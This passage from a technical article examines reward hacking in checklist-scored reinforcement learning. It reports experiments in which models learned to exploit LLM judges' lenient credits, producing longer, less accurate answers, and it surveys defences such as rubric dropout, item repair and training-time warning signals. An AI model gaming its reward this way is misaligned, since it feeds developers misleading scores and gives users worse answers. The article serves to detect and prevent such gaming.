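With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Two larger models showed the same pattern in medicine. The increase in wrong credits is better evidence of gaming than their level, because the measure includes only verdicts that have just changed to "met", and random judge errors are common among those.

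The panel can also be wrong. On about 3,200 expert-labelled items in each subject, its members matched the experts about as well as GPT-OSS-120B did, so some of the credits that GPT-OSS-120B gave and the panel rejected may have been correct. GPT-4o-mini matched the experts less well.

HealthBench gave a separate measure of the medical models. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the score rose from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200, then slipped to 27.7 by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B, it reached 31.9 and ended at 31.6. Even the model trained with the weaker judge finished above its starting score, but stopping earlier would have preserved more of the gain.

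The researchers had models sort all 53,447 wrong credits by cause. In 36%, the item required several things and the answer contained only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer implied or left out. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a general mention of the topic. The two judges made these errors in nearly the same proportions, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many.

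### Faults that no item covers

For the medical model trained with the more accurate judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the panel used the checklist to compare its answers with those of the original model and preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without the checklist, the panel preferred the original model on 78.4%. It also rated both models from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
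|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the checklist weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the answers became nearly three times as long and contained more false claims. This is consistent with the lack of penalties causing the decline in quality, but the researchers didn't test that explanation by retraining the model with a more balanced checklist.

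Comparing the two training judges gives a rough idea of how much of the decline came from judge errors. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Training with GPT-OSS-120B, the better judge, avoided 58% of the drop in medicine and 81% in science. The rest came from missing checklist items and the errors that GPT-OSS-120B still made. Each figure comes from a single training run, so repeating the experiment could change these shares.

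The evidence against the trained model also depends on the panel's instructions for grading without a checklist, which were to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. This standard is reasonable, but it may have strengthened the panel's preference for the original model, and no human graders made the same comparison. On HealthBench's questions, the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points.

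These experiments trained models to write answers, not to carry out tasks with tools, so the rates may differ for agents, but the same gap could still arise. An agent trained on the original six-item invoice checklist would get the same reward for emailing the wrong supplier's total as for emailing the right one.

### Making the rewards harder to exploit

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random 30% to 50% of the items from the reward at each training step, so that the model couldn't count on any one item. GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 regularly graded the model on a separate benchmark. With every item kept, Sonnet's score for their largest model trained on science peaked near step 200 and had fallen 21.5 points by step 600. With about half the items removed at each step, it fell 16.4 points.

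Overlapping items make random removal less effective. If *r* items reward the same thing and training removes each one with probability *f*, all of them disappear together with probability

*fʳ*.

With three such items and *f* = 0.5, this happens only 12.5% of the time. Removing similar items as a group raises the chance to 50%, and Yang and colleagues found that group removal improved Sonnet's scores further.

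Developers can also repair checklist items. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) had one model write answers meant to score high while violating an item's purpose, and a second model check whether the answers did both. Rewriting the items cut the share of successful attempts from 46.4% to 36.0%, with almost no loss of agreement between judges. Checklists on which judges agreed closely could still be easy to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) also repairs items before training begins, so a developer can combine it with random removal.

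Developers can also combine checklist rewards with rewards based on known answers. The survey by Chen and colleagues cites an experiment in which the combination worked better than either alone.

### Signs to monitor during training

The clearest warning that an agent is learning to satisfy a biased judge is that its checklist item scores rise while human grades on tasks kept out of training stay level or fall. Between human reviews, a stronger judge from a different model family can grade the same outputs. Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed bias in the original judge would produce a constant gap between the two judges' scores. A widening gap is therefore more worrying than a large, stable one, although it could also arise because the stronger judge's errors change as the agent's outputs do.

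Other signs can help locate the cause:

- People or the stronger judge reject a growing share of the items that the training judge has newly marked as met.
- Scores improve on items about including things, but not on items about errors or unwanted actions.
- The outputs become longer or more alike.
- Graders who compare outputs without the checklist prefer an earlier version of the model.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that needs no second judge. They had the trained model write answers with the checklist in its instructions, then calculated how likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. The signal is the average, per token, of

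log *p*(answer | question) − log *p*(answer | question, checklist).

The measure is normally negative and moves towards zero as the model learns to produce such answers unprompted. In all four runs, it peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training. It can't reveal an item missing from the checklist, because it relies on the same checklist. In the medical run with the better judge, it kept improving to the end even though the panel, when grading without the checklist, preferred the original model.

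To test such warning signs, a developer needs to know when the gaming began. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a judge so they could identify that point, and tried using an agent to find it from training logs.

People also need to grade enough runs. If they grade 100 runs from each of two versions of an agent, the 95% margin on the difference in pass rates can be as wide as 14 points either way, so a fall of 5 points could be due to chance. Using the same tasks for both versions usually narrows the margin. If further grading confirms the fall, the developer should return to the last version that people graded well and repair the judge or the items before training continues.
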